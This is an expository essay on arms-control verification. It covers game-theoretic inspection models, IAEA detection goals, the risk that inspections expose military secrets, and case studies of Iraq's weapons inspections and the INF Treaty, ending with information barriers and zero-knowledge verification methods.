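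Russia's conduct in 2022 and 2023 offers another kind of evidence, because a government that fears inspectors should still be willing to share less revealing information. Putin complained about attacks on Russian bases, and drones did strike the bomber base at Engels in December 2022. A government at war has good reason to keep its enemy's supporters away from such places. But Moscow had refused inspections four months before that strike. In 2023 it also stopped sending twice-yearly declarations, which it had sent for 12 years without having to let any foreigner onto a Russian base. A wish to punish Washington for supporting Ukraine explains this better than fear of inspectors does. Records of what Russian commanders advised in the summer of 2022 would be stronger evidence than these inferences, but they are unlikely to become public soon.

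## How much detection is enough

A 90% chance of finding a secret assembly line in Belmar would satisfy some of Arden's legislators and alarm others. They can't settle the argument from the percentage alone, because deterrence also depends on what Belmar would gain by escaping detection and what it would lose if inspectors found the line.

Suppose the line is worth $100 million to Belmar if nobody finds it, and discovery would leave Belmar $300 million worse off than if it had complied. If *p* is the chance of detection, *G* the gain from escaping and *L* the loss from getting caught, cheating does not pay when

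*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

which is the same as *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). With these figures the threshold is 25%. Inspectors who would miss the line more often than they found it could still deter Belmar from building it.

If Arden would only protest, and the protest would cost Belmar $10 million, the threshold rises to 91%. Arden could raise the chance of detection from 50% to 70%, perhaps by paying for many more visits, but Belmar would still make an average profit of $23 million from cheating, down from $45 million. Arden could deter Belmar at the original 50% with a response that cost Belmar more than $100 million.

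Belmar may also doubt that Arden would respond at all. If Belmar expects Arden to act on half the violations it detects, it would see a 90% chance of detection as a 45% chance of punishment. Even perfect inspection would raise that only to 50%. With a penalty of $80 million the threshold is 56%, so better inspection could not deter Belmar until it took Arden's threats more seriously.

Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He distinguished several things a violator might fear: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further. Restoration may be a weak deterrent. If Arden merely reopens its own assembly lines, Belmar loses the benefits of the cap but keeps the drones it built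 in the meantime.

### Dresher's inspection game

A single figure for the chance of detection doesn't account for the fact that inspectors usually have a limited number of visits and the host can count how many are left. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, studied how best to spread a fixed number of inspections over a fixed series of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

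In the simplest version, Arden has *m* inspections to use over *n* periods, and Belmar can cheat at most once. In each period, Arden decides whether to inspect and Belmar simultaneously decides whether to cheat. An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches it. Arden scores +1 if it catches Belmar, −1 if it misses the violation, and 0 if Belmar never cheats. Belmar's score is the opposite of Arden's.

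With two months and one inspection, Arden faces a dilemma. If it inspects in the first month, Belmar can cheat safely in the second. If it waits, it can cover the second month, but the first is unguarded. Arden's scores are:

| | Belmar complies in month one | Belmar cheats in month one |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden inspects in month one** | −1 | +1 |
| **Arden waits** | 0 | −1 |

Arden does best by inspecting in month one with probability 1/3. Its average score is then −1/3 whatever Belmar does in that month. Belmar would wait for the second month if Arden inspected more often, and would cheat in the first if Arden inspected less often.

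The same reasoning extends to longer games. Let V(*n*, *m*) be Arden's average score when *n* periods and *m* inspections remain and both sides play as well as they can. If Belmar complies in this period, Arden goes on to a game worth V(*n*−1, *m*−1) if it inspected and V(*n*−1, *m*) if it did not. If Belmar cheats, Arden scores +1 or −1. Arden chooses its probability of inspecting, *p*, so that its average score is the same in both cases:

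V(*n*, *m*) = *p*V(*n*−1, *m*−1) + (1 − *p*)V(*n*−1, *m*) = *p* − (1 − *p*)

Eliminating *p* gives a rule for calculating each game from shorter ones:

V(*n*, *m*) = [V(*n*−1, *m*−1) + V(*n*−1, *m*)] / [2 + V(*n*−1, *m*) − V(*n*−1, *m*−1)]

The calculation starts from two easy cases. With no inspections left, Belmar cheats safely and Arden scores −1. With an inspection for every remaining period, Belmar complies and Arden scores 0. Dresher found and proved the general solution:

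V(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n*−1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For 12 months and three inspections, the top of the fraction is 165 and the bottom is 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299, so Arden's average score is about −0.55. With seven inspections, it is −330/3,302, or about −0.10. If Belmar cheated in the first month, Arden would catch the violation about 22% of the time with three inspections and 45% of the time with seven.

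In the test ban talks of early 1963, Soviet negotiators would accept three inspections a year and American negotiators wanted seven. The calculation illustrates what can be at stake in a quota, but it does not model that treaty or any other. Real inspectors can visit on the right day and look in the wrong place, or arrive months late and still find traces of a violation. They can also use satellites and seismometers to decide where to go. And no government values the outcomes at exactly +1 and −1.

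Changing those values matters as much as changing the number of visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalised Dresher's formula to allow for different penalties. Over 12 months, with the gain from one undetected violation set at 1, it gives these average gains for Belmar:

| Penalty if caught | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the game ends | 0.75 | 0.42 |
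| Equal to the gain | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Four times the gain | 0.22 | 0.001 |

Belmar has less to gain under three inspections with a heavy penalty than under seven with no penalty. An American negotiator who traded four inspections for a credible promise of sanctions might therefore be better off, at least in this game.

Belmar might also cheat repeatedly and keep its gains until Arden caught it. If it cheated as often as it could, with a penalty equal to each gain, its average total would be about 1.66 with three inspections and 0.15 with seven. The four extra visits help Arden much more in this case than against a single violation. But von Stengel found that Arden's best schedule is the same however many violations Belmar intends, provided the penalty stays in proportion to the gain. This is useful because inspectors seldom know how many violations they have missed.

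### Announcing the odds

Arden gains under Dresher's scoring when it catches Belmar, but it would probably rather Belmar had complied, since a violation means the agreement has failed to prevent cheating. The Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler took this preference into account in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966), where he allowed the inspector to announce its odds of inspecting in advance. The other side can't make a matching threat, because it would have to say openly that it will break its promise to comply.

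In this version of the earlier game with two months and one inspection, a caught violation costs Arden half a point, while a missed one still costs it a full point. Without an announcement, Belmar cheats in the first month with probability 2/3, and Arden loses 2/3 of a point on average. Belmar can't just comply in the first month, because if Arden expected that, it would save its inspection for the second month, and Belmar would then want to cheat in the first.

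Arden can avoid this by announcing that it will roll a die and inspect in the first month if the die shows one or two. Belmar then does equally well whether it cheats or complies that month, and a slightly higher chance of inspection would make complying better. Belmar complies in the first month. In the second, it cheats only if Arden has already used its visit. Arden's average loss falls to 1/3 of a point, and Belmar does no worse than before.

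Arden announces the odds of an inspection and keeps the date secret. It also has to convince Belmar that it will roll the die, since after several quiet years Arden's finance ministry may want to save the cost of the visits. Writing the inspection rate into the treaty and drawing the dates in front of both parties would help.

Even with the announcement, Belmar can cheat safely after Arden's last inspection. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an average frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. If Belmar's gain and loss were equal, Arden could deter it by inspecting each month with a probability just above one half. No month would be safe for cheating, so an average of just over six visits a year would be enough, whereas a fixed seven still left Belmar something to gain. But Arden would make more than seven visits in about one year in five, and Belmar might refuse an agreement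 with no upper limit.

### When the alarm is wrong

So far Arden's inspectors have never accused Belmar falsely, but real instruments make errors and records contain mistakes. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats inspection as an extension of a statistical test, in which the inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a real violation.

Suppose each inspection has a 95% chance of catching a violation and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at an innocent site. If inspectors visit 1,000 sites, ten of which are breaking the rules, they will catch about nine or ten violations and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be genuine. If they repeat the inspection after every alarm, and the errors are independent, they will catch about nine violations with only two or three false alarms. But the second inspection takes time, which a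 cheat could use to remove the evidence.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If innocent hosts face accusations with probability *α* and suffer the same loss as guilty ones, cheating doesn't pay when

(*p* − *α*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*G*

With the original gain of $100 million and loss of $300 million, a 40% chance of detection easily deters Belmar if there are no false alarms. If an honest Belmar would still face a 25% chance of accusation, the left side falls to $45 million and the right side is $60 million. Belmar now does better by cheating, because honesty only reduces its chance of being accused from 40% to 25%.

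Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more violations. Avenhaus and Krieger note in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that as the chance of a false alarm approaches zero, the chance of missing a violation generally approaches certainty. A false alarm usually harms both sides, so one side's loss is not always the other's gain. Even hostile governments therefore share an interest in choosing an instrument that both consider reliable.

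### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA has had to put numbers on these choices. Its model safeguards agreement calls for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection, but it does not specify the quantities or the detection time. In 1977 an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures for both, and for the probabilities of detection and false alarm. The agency accepted the figures as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements.

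A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA set it at 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. Cochran argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that this is about eight times too high. His organisation, the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that a skilled state would need 2.5 kilograms for a one-kiloton bomb and 5 kilograms for a 20-kiloton bomb, which is somewhat more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

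The definition greatly affects the inspectors' workload. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 2.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A state that wanted 25 kilograms would have to empty ten of them, and inspectors who opened 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty. If the significant quantity were about 3 kilograms, the state would need to take material from only two containers. Inspectors who opened 20 would then detect the theft about 36% of the time, and they would have to open 69 to get back to 90%.

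Timeliness depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into parts for a bomb, which the agency calls the conversion time. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. Cochran thinks this estimate is reasonable, because workers at Los Alamos probably finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The agency estimates one to three months for material in used reactor fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

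The agency's detection goals, as Cochran described them, were one month for material ready for use in weapons, three months for such material in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. A state could therefore finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the first deadline. Even detection within ten days would leave little time for the agency to report to its board, the board to inform the Security Council, and anyone to apply pressure. Cochran added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

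Measurement errors make diversion especially hard to detect at large plants. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. One that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year might process 800 kilograms of plutonium, and the inventory would typically be uncertain by 0.5% to 1%. That is 4 to 8 kilograms, or half to all of one significant quantity. An alarm set to go off at such a small discrepancy would often go off when the operator had diverted nothing. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimates that a state could divert a significant quantity from one of them in about a month without detection.

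Since then, the agency has moved further towards tailoring inspections to each country's nuclear industry, technical abilities and record of cooperation. The IAEA (2022) acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It expects better detection to deter more, but it can't say how much more.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

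American governments have usually stated their standard for verification in words. In the 1970s they asked for "adequate" verification of treaties with the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which it presented as stricter. Eugene Rostow, the head of the US arms control agency, said in 1981 that the administration would seek provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely, though nobody could eliminate them.

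Dewey (1987) defends the change in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper. He says the earlier negotiators made several mistaken assumptions, including that the mere possibility of detection deters violations and that secret advantages would be too small to matter. His main evidence is a large radar that Moscow built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. American intelligence missed the radar for about 18 months, and complaints through the treaty's joint commission achieved little.

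The radar is better evidence about penalties than about detection. An eighteen-month delay in detecting stolen plutonium would be disastrous, but the Americans found this radar while it was still under construction. The United States had time to respond but could not agree on how, the weakness Iklé had warned about in 1960.

Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, gave the Senate a more precise definition of "effective" in 1988: the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Like the IAEA's goals, this requires judgements about quantity and time. Governments and their critics can also disagree about which violations are militarily significant. Scientific American's *Getting Out of the Starting Block* uses the same standard, deterring militarily significant violations, to argue that verification should not hold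 up major cuts in nuclear arms.

The word "effective" also left open what inspectors could do. On 24 August 1987, as talks on intermediate-range missiles neared their end, the administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of missile factories and limited short-notice inspections to a few sites chosen in advance, although Soviet missiles had not become easier to find. A government can relax its demands this much while keeping the same official standard, particularly when its own factories would have to admit inspectors too.

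### Choices that calculation can't make

Avenhaus and Krieger separate technical parameters, such as the probability of detection, from political ones, such as how much a government would gain from cheating. Inspectors who assume the other side will cheat, and who only want to catch the cheating as early as possible, can often find the best inspection schedule from the technical parameters alone. To know whether the schedule will deter cheating, they also need the political ones.

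Arden can use mathematics to work out how many containers to open, how to spread its visits over a year, and how many more violations it will miss if it demands fewer false alarms. It can also identify bad bargains, such as paying for twice as many visits when the penalty is too weak to deter anyone. These results are only as good as the estimates behind them. Engineers can test an instrument on known samples, but they have no such test for how much Belmar's government values a secret assembly line.

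The two legislators who disagreed about a 90% chance of detection may therefore accept the same formula but disagree about the values of *G* and *L*. They may also disagree about how much danger Arden should accept if deterrence fails. The chance that Belmar cheats depends on Belmar's gains and losses, but cheating could harm Arden far more than it benefits Belmar.

Negotiators can agree in advance on a permitted error rate and a procedure for repeating a test, but someone still has to judge whether an alarm indicates a violation. An instrument can't detect whether a missing declaration was a clerical mistake.

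How much detection is enough also depends on how many weapons the agreement allows. Twenty hidden warheads would have added a little over 1% to either side's force under New START's cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, but they would add 40% under a cap of 50. Inspections that were good enough for the first agreement might fall far short for the second, even with equally good instruments.

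## Whether inspection reveals more than it assures

When Belmar admitted an inspector in Dresher's game, it lost only a chance to cheat. Real inspectors also notice things they weren't sent to check. A team that comes to count drones may see that the factory depends on a single power line, that the guns guarding the factory have no ammunition and that nobody has paid the workers for months. Arden could use all of this in a war.

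Coe and Vaynman built a model in which inspection can make the inspected country less secure. Arden must see enough to be sure that Belmar is complying, but not so much that it would rather use the information against Belmar than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

### The game

The two states are dividing something they both want, such as control over a border region. Only Belmar can arm, and Arden wants to prevent it. They play in rounds, each with the same order of moves:

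1. Arden gets a report on whether Belmar tried to arm in the previous round.
2. Arden either acts against Belmar, which ends the game in conflict, or offers it a share of the region for this round.
3. Belmar opens itself to Arden's monitoring or stays closed.
4. Belmar accepts the offer or rejects it. A rejection also ends the game in conflict.
5. If Belmar accepted, it decides in secret whether to pay for an attempt to arm.

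If the attempt succeeds, Arden finds out at once and has to make more generous offers from then on, because Belmar is stronger. If it fails, Arden may still detect it, and is more likely to if Belmar is open. The report can miss an attempt but never gives a false alarm. "Conflict" covers any costly step Arden might take to keep its advantage, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own.

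Without a deal, Belmar stays closed and keeps trying to arm. It stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide the attempts, since Arden already knows that Belmar has strong reasons to arm.

### A deal without inspectors

Suppose the region is worth 1 in each round and both states value the next round at 0.9 of the present one. Lasting peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, to the two states combined. An attempt to arm lowers Belmar's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in five. A conflict now would be worth 4.5 to Arden and 4 to Belmar and would destroy the remaining 1.5. Once armed, Belmar could get 9.

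If Arden tolerated Belmar's attempts, Belmar could expect about 5.4 from making one every round, and Arden could expect about 4.2. Arden does better by starting a conflict, so without a deal it will start one.

A deal would save the 1.5 that conflict destroys. Arden won't accept less than 4.5, so it can promise Belmar at most 5.5. If Belmar complies, that promise is worth 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, because it starts in the next round. If Belmar cheats and Arden detects failed attempts with probability *p*, Belmar can expect

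−0.1 + 0.9[0.2 × 9 + 0.8(*p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 5.5)] = 5.48 − 1.08*p*

If Belmar cheats, it loses 0.1 for the attempt and has a 20% chance of ending up armed. Otherwise, Arden either catches the attempt and the two fight, or misses it and the deal goes on. Complying is at least as good for Belmar as cheating if *p* is about 0.49 or more. If Arden's satellites and spies are that good, the two states can make a closed deal.

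In general, a closed deal is possible when

δ[λ + *p*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *B*) − *k*

Here δ is the value placed on the next round, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. *S* is what the deal saves, *N* is what Belmar gets once armed, and *B* is what it gets without a deal. The left side is the share of the savings that Belmar risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

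### When access is harmless and when it is not

Suppose Arden's satellites would detect only 30% of failed attempts. Belmar could raise that rate by admitting inspectors. If nothing the inspectors saw would help Arden in a conflict, the same calculation would apply, and raising detection to 49% would be enough.

Coe and Vaynman prove that when access is harmless, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however much Belmar wants to arm. If monitoring were perfect, Arden would learn of any attempt to arm immediately and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore weaken neither side and would save the cost of arming and conflict. Because both sides gain from the deal, it can hold even if monitoring is somewhat imperfect.

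The proof assumes that Belmar is unlikely to succeed in arming itself within a single round. If an attempt succeeded more than about 32% of the time and the other numbers stayed the same, even certain detection would not be enough, because Belmar would too often be armed before Arden could act. Arden could shorten the rounds by collecting reports more often, but this would help only if it could also respond faster.

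Now suppose that inspectors learn things that raise Arden's value from conflict from 4.5 to 5 and lower Belmar's from 4 to 3.6. Arden can get 5 by attacking while Belmar is exposed, so it will keep the deal only if the deal gives it at least that much. It can now promise Belmar no more than 5, which makes complying worth 4.5 to Belmar. Cheating is worth 5.12 − 1.008*p*, so the chance of detection must reach about 62% to deter it. Inspection has raised the detection rate that inspectors must achieve, because it has reduced what Arden is willing to offer Belmar for complying.

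Belmar could also expel the inspectors and arm openly. Arden would notice at once, but it would lose the advantages that access gave it. This option is worth −0.1 + 0.9(0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4) = 4.4 to Belmar, slightly less than the 4.5 it gets from complying. If access raised Arden's value from conflict above about 5.11, Arden would have to keep so much for itself that Belmar would do better to expel the inspectors. Better detection could not preserve the deal, because Belmar would be arming openly.

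An open deal therefore has to meet a second condition:

δ[1/(1 − δ) − *A*] ≥ δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*B*] − *k*

*A* is what Arden would get from a conflict while Belmar was open, and *B* is what Belmar would get from a conflict while it was closed. The first condition still applies, using the values for a conflict under open monitoring.

More access usually improves detection and exposes more secrets at the same time. Suppose Arden starts with 30% detection from its satellites, and each further ten percentage points raise its value from conflict by a fixed amount and lower Belmar's by four-fifths of that amount. With the other numbers unchanged, the results are:

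| Arden's gain in conflict per ten points of detection | Detection Arden needs | Most detection Belmar can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 55% | 91% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 70% | 61% | No |

In the last row, inspections weak enough for Belmar to accept would be too weak to satisfy Arden, so the negotiators could not reach agreement by changing the number of visits.

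The model leaves out the cost of running inspections, which is usually small compared with the cost of an arms race. It also assumes that inspectors learn nothing that would strengthen Belmar's position, since Belmar would already have advertised any such facts. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and let each inspect the other. The main results are similar, but a deal can now fail because access is too dangerous for either state.

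How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the activity being limited. A uranium enrichment plant is large, works slowly and is hard to disguise, so inspectors can check a ban on making bomb fuel by visiting a few known sites. Turning existing fuel into a weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases, and explosives tests for a bomb can pass for ordinary ones. Inspectors checking for this weapons work would have to look around the bases.

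How much inspections reveal also depends on the host's political system. They reveal less in a country where newspapers report freely and private companies own the relevant plants than in one where the army owns the plants and also protects the regime.

### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, a UN Security Council resolution required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arms Control Association explains that the resolution linked sanctions relief to disarmament and placed the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had to declare its programmes, and inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, had to check the declarations.

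The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, which introduces a talk by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, says that Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraqi officials kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States led an invasion to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

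Coe and Vaynman argue that no closed deal was possible. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear bomb before the war and still had the scientists, so it could have rearmed quickly. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme, and inspectors learned of concealed parts of the weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family quarrel. In 2002 American analysts had little direct evidence that the programmes were continuing, but they were so used to Iraqi concealment that this did not reassure them.

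Inspections thorough enough to establish whether Iraq was hiding weapons work would have endangered Saddam Hussein, because the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, so an inspector could have learned how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, was also responsible for his personal safety.

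Iraq's behaviour fits this account. Almost all the inspections it obstructed were of sites connected with Saddam's security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own safety.

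Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. That claim is harder to accept, because Iraq may have had another reason to hold back. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) finds that sanctions became less likely to end whether Iraq admitted more about its past weapons work or denied it. In the model, Arden can reward Belmar's honesty with a better settlement. If Iraq's leaders did not expect such a reward, they had little reason to open up even where inspection was harmless.

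Braut-Hegghammer also stresses the gap between what Iraq's leaders ordered and what their subordinates did. In August 1995 Saddam told officials to cooperate fully, yet they kept acting as if they had something to hide. The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it can't explain why a guard would delay inspectors against orders.

Saddam also risked little by obstructing inspectors. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that if he delayed them for an hour or two while his staff cleared a site, the worst he could expect was continued sanctions and very limited military strikes. He believed that the United States must already know the true state of his programmes, so he may have seen less need to prove his innocence than American officials supposed.

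Scholars also dispute the war's causes. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into a "security school" and a "hegemony school". The security school thinks the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, in which case convincing inspections might have prevented the war. The hegemony school thinks the administration invaded to preserve and extend American dominance. If that is right, Washington might have found another reason to invade.

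Much of the danger that inspections posed to Saddam came from the American campaign to overthrow him. Washington could have ended the campaign, but it would have had trouble proving this to Saddam, who had survived several coup plots. An American-led team later searched Iraq thoroughly and at modest cost. Coe and Vaynman use this search to show that enough access was physically possible, but it took place after the government that feared access had fallen.

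The inspectors accomplished more than they could prove. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, they eliminated most of Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities without its full cooperation. The political science blog Duck of Minerva suggests that even incomplete inspections can help by denying a government the cheapest places to build weapons. This makes cheating more expensive, so a smaller reward may be enough to prevent it. Saddam's remaining hiding places may therefore have been less useful than Washington feared, even though Washington could not see inside them.

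### From any factory to one factory gate

The talks on intermediate-range missiles tested what happens when negotiators narrow inspections. The missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify a ban. In the first round of talks, which broke off in 1983, the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet negotiators refused because they thought the inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of weapons the treaty did not cover.

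The American government later realised that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth aircraft, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. Officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States moved towards more limited inspections, but one Soviet plant remained a problem because it made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the plant in sealed canisters. If American inspectors had opened every canister, they would have seen the design of a missile that the Soviet Union was entitled to keep.

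The solution was to station inspectors at the factory gate with an x-ray machine. The second stages of the two missiles had different dimensions, so the machine only had to measure that part through the canister. The inspectors would learn whether the missile was an SS-20 and very little else. In return, the United States accepted Soviet monitors at one of its own plants. The treaty also provided for short-notice visits to listed sites and for inspectors to watch the destruction of missiles. Both sides knew these measures would not catch every violation.

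Negotiators had settled the limits by November 1987, and when senior officials met that month, the remaining questions were mostly about verification, including which American sites to exclude. The parties were still worried about access after agreeing on the substance, which is evidence that inspection disputes are not usually excuses. Even after the signing, Soviet officials complained that the x-ray images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed.

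New equipment probably had less to do with the breakthrough than the x-ray machine suggests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report for the US Congress, says that Sandia National Laboratories began studying how to monitor a factory's gate and perimeter in late 1983 but did not focus on a particular design until late 1986. Both governments had accepted the principle of inspection by the time they signed the treaty in December 1987, when a separate neutron detector for telling the two missiles apart at former SS-20 bases was still not ready.

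The Soviet shift away from secrecy under Gorbachev also mattered, though the army resisted it. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspecting conventional forces in Europe, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, thought people resisted inspections largely to hide the country's inadequacies. By 1987 the Soviets were proposing to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted them only at the gates.

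### Judging the danger afterwards

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the danger of inspection went from severe to mild between the two rounds. The American proposals did become less intrusive. On the Soviet side, the bases and divisions were much the same as before, but the leaders had changed their opinion of how much harm inspectors could do. This makes the theory hard to test, because whether a government refuses or accepts inspectors, a historian can find officials whose stated view of the danger fits the decision.

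Coe and Vaynman judge two similar fears of exposing military weakness differently. They treat Britain's wish to hide its depleted stocks between the wars as a response to a severe security risk. Akhromeyev feared much the same thing in 1986, but they count his objection mainly as a wish to spare the army embarrassment. The cases do differ, since Britain worried that France would stop trusting its promise of protection against Germany, whereas most of the Politburo doubted that the United States would exploit what it saw. Still, a scholar who did not know how the two cases turned out might have rated the dangers equally.

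In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's armed forces. It concluded that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. It tried to work out which side would gain more in each field, and expected the Soviet Union to learn a great deal about atomic research. Because nobody yet had a treaty to defend or a failure to explain, the study is better evidence than later accounts that officials took the danger of exposing secrets seriously.

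Public positions on inspection can be unreliable. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would not have considered safe, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and be blamed for it. A Soviet refusal in such a case does not show that inspection was the only obstacle to an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods, with different weapons and kinds of state, and found harmful access in all of them. They did not draw a random sample or count how often governments made a deal despite severe danger, or failed to make one when the danger was mild. They point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much spending an agreement would have prevented if inspections had been harmless. The politics-first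 explanation remains a serious alternative for some of that spending.

### Showing less

If harmful access does block agreements, negotiators should look for ways to prove compliance while revealing fewer other facts, such as managed access. Belmar could, for example, lead the inspectors through its factory along a marked route and let them count finished drones at the end.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that visits to the bases could have given the United States useful information for an attack, so Iran might have rejected any agreement that required them. Inspecting civilian sites carries that risk too. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment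 plants in June 2025, though the locations of those plants had been public for years.

Excluding a site works only if a violation would probably show up somewhere else. An Iranian bomb would have needed nuclear fuel, so inspectors who watched the fuel plants might detect a weapons programme without visiting military bases. Iraq's palaces were harder to exclude because they might have contained an entire biological laboratory. UNSCOM adopted special procedures for sensitive sites in June 1996, but confrontations continued.

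Another approach is to use an instrument that reveals only one fact, as the x-ray machine did at the Soviet factory gate. For nuclear warheads, engineers have worked on information barriers, which sit between a detector and the inspector. The detector may record details of the warhead's design, but the barrier passes on only an agreed result, such as a green light for a match and a red light otherwise. The parties may still suspect that the barrier itself contains hidden sensors or gives rigged readings.

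Researchers have also looked for ways to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrow an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Belmar wants to prove that a sealed engine is the same type as one that both sides already accept as genuine. A beam passing through a genuine engine adds 600 counts to a detector. To hide that number, Belmar secretly loads 400 counts into each of two detectors before the test. Arden then decides which detector to use on which engine. If both engines are genuine, both detectors end at 1,000, the total agreed in advance, and Arden learns only that the engines match.

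If the second engine is a fake that adds 500 counts, Belmar could load one detector with 500 to bring the total to 1,000. But Arden might use that detector on the genuine engine, where it would read 1,100. Belmar has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each test, and about a 3% chance of escaping it five times in a row. A real version also has to account for measurement noise, and Arden still needs good reason to believe the first engine is genuine.

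Rivals can also give full access to a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, because Arden gets its answer and Belmar's other secrets stay with the monitor. But Arden has to trust the monitor to report a violation, and Belmar has to trust that none of the monitor's staff are spying for Arden. UNSCOM was supposed to be such a monitor, but the CIA's use of its teams gave Iraq a reason to distrust the next one.

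### Better sensors and better spies

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether better technology makes verification easier to agree on depends on who controls the sensor and what the host can find out about it. An improved satellite helps Arden verify a closed deal and adds no new danger for Belmar, because Arden would use the satellite anyway. An improved sensor inside Belmar's factory may help Arden check the drones, but it may also pick up things an older model would have missed.

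Belmar can accept such a sensor more easily if the two sides can restrict what it collects and Belmar can confirm that the restriction works, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A human inspector doesn't meet these conditions well. Belmar can decide where he goes and how long he stays, and can confiscate his notes when he leaves, but it can't stop him from turning his head or find out what he remembers. A camera fixed to the wall is easier to control, since the parties can agree on its resolution and where it points.

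The newest equipment is often a poor choice for inspections. A state may be unable to prove that its advanced sensor collects only what the treaty allows without revealing how the sensor works, which it may want to keep secret from the other side. Older equipment that both sides understand can therefore be the better choice, even if it produces worse data. The global network that monitors for nuclear tests benefits because its member states know how the instruments work and have practised using them together.

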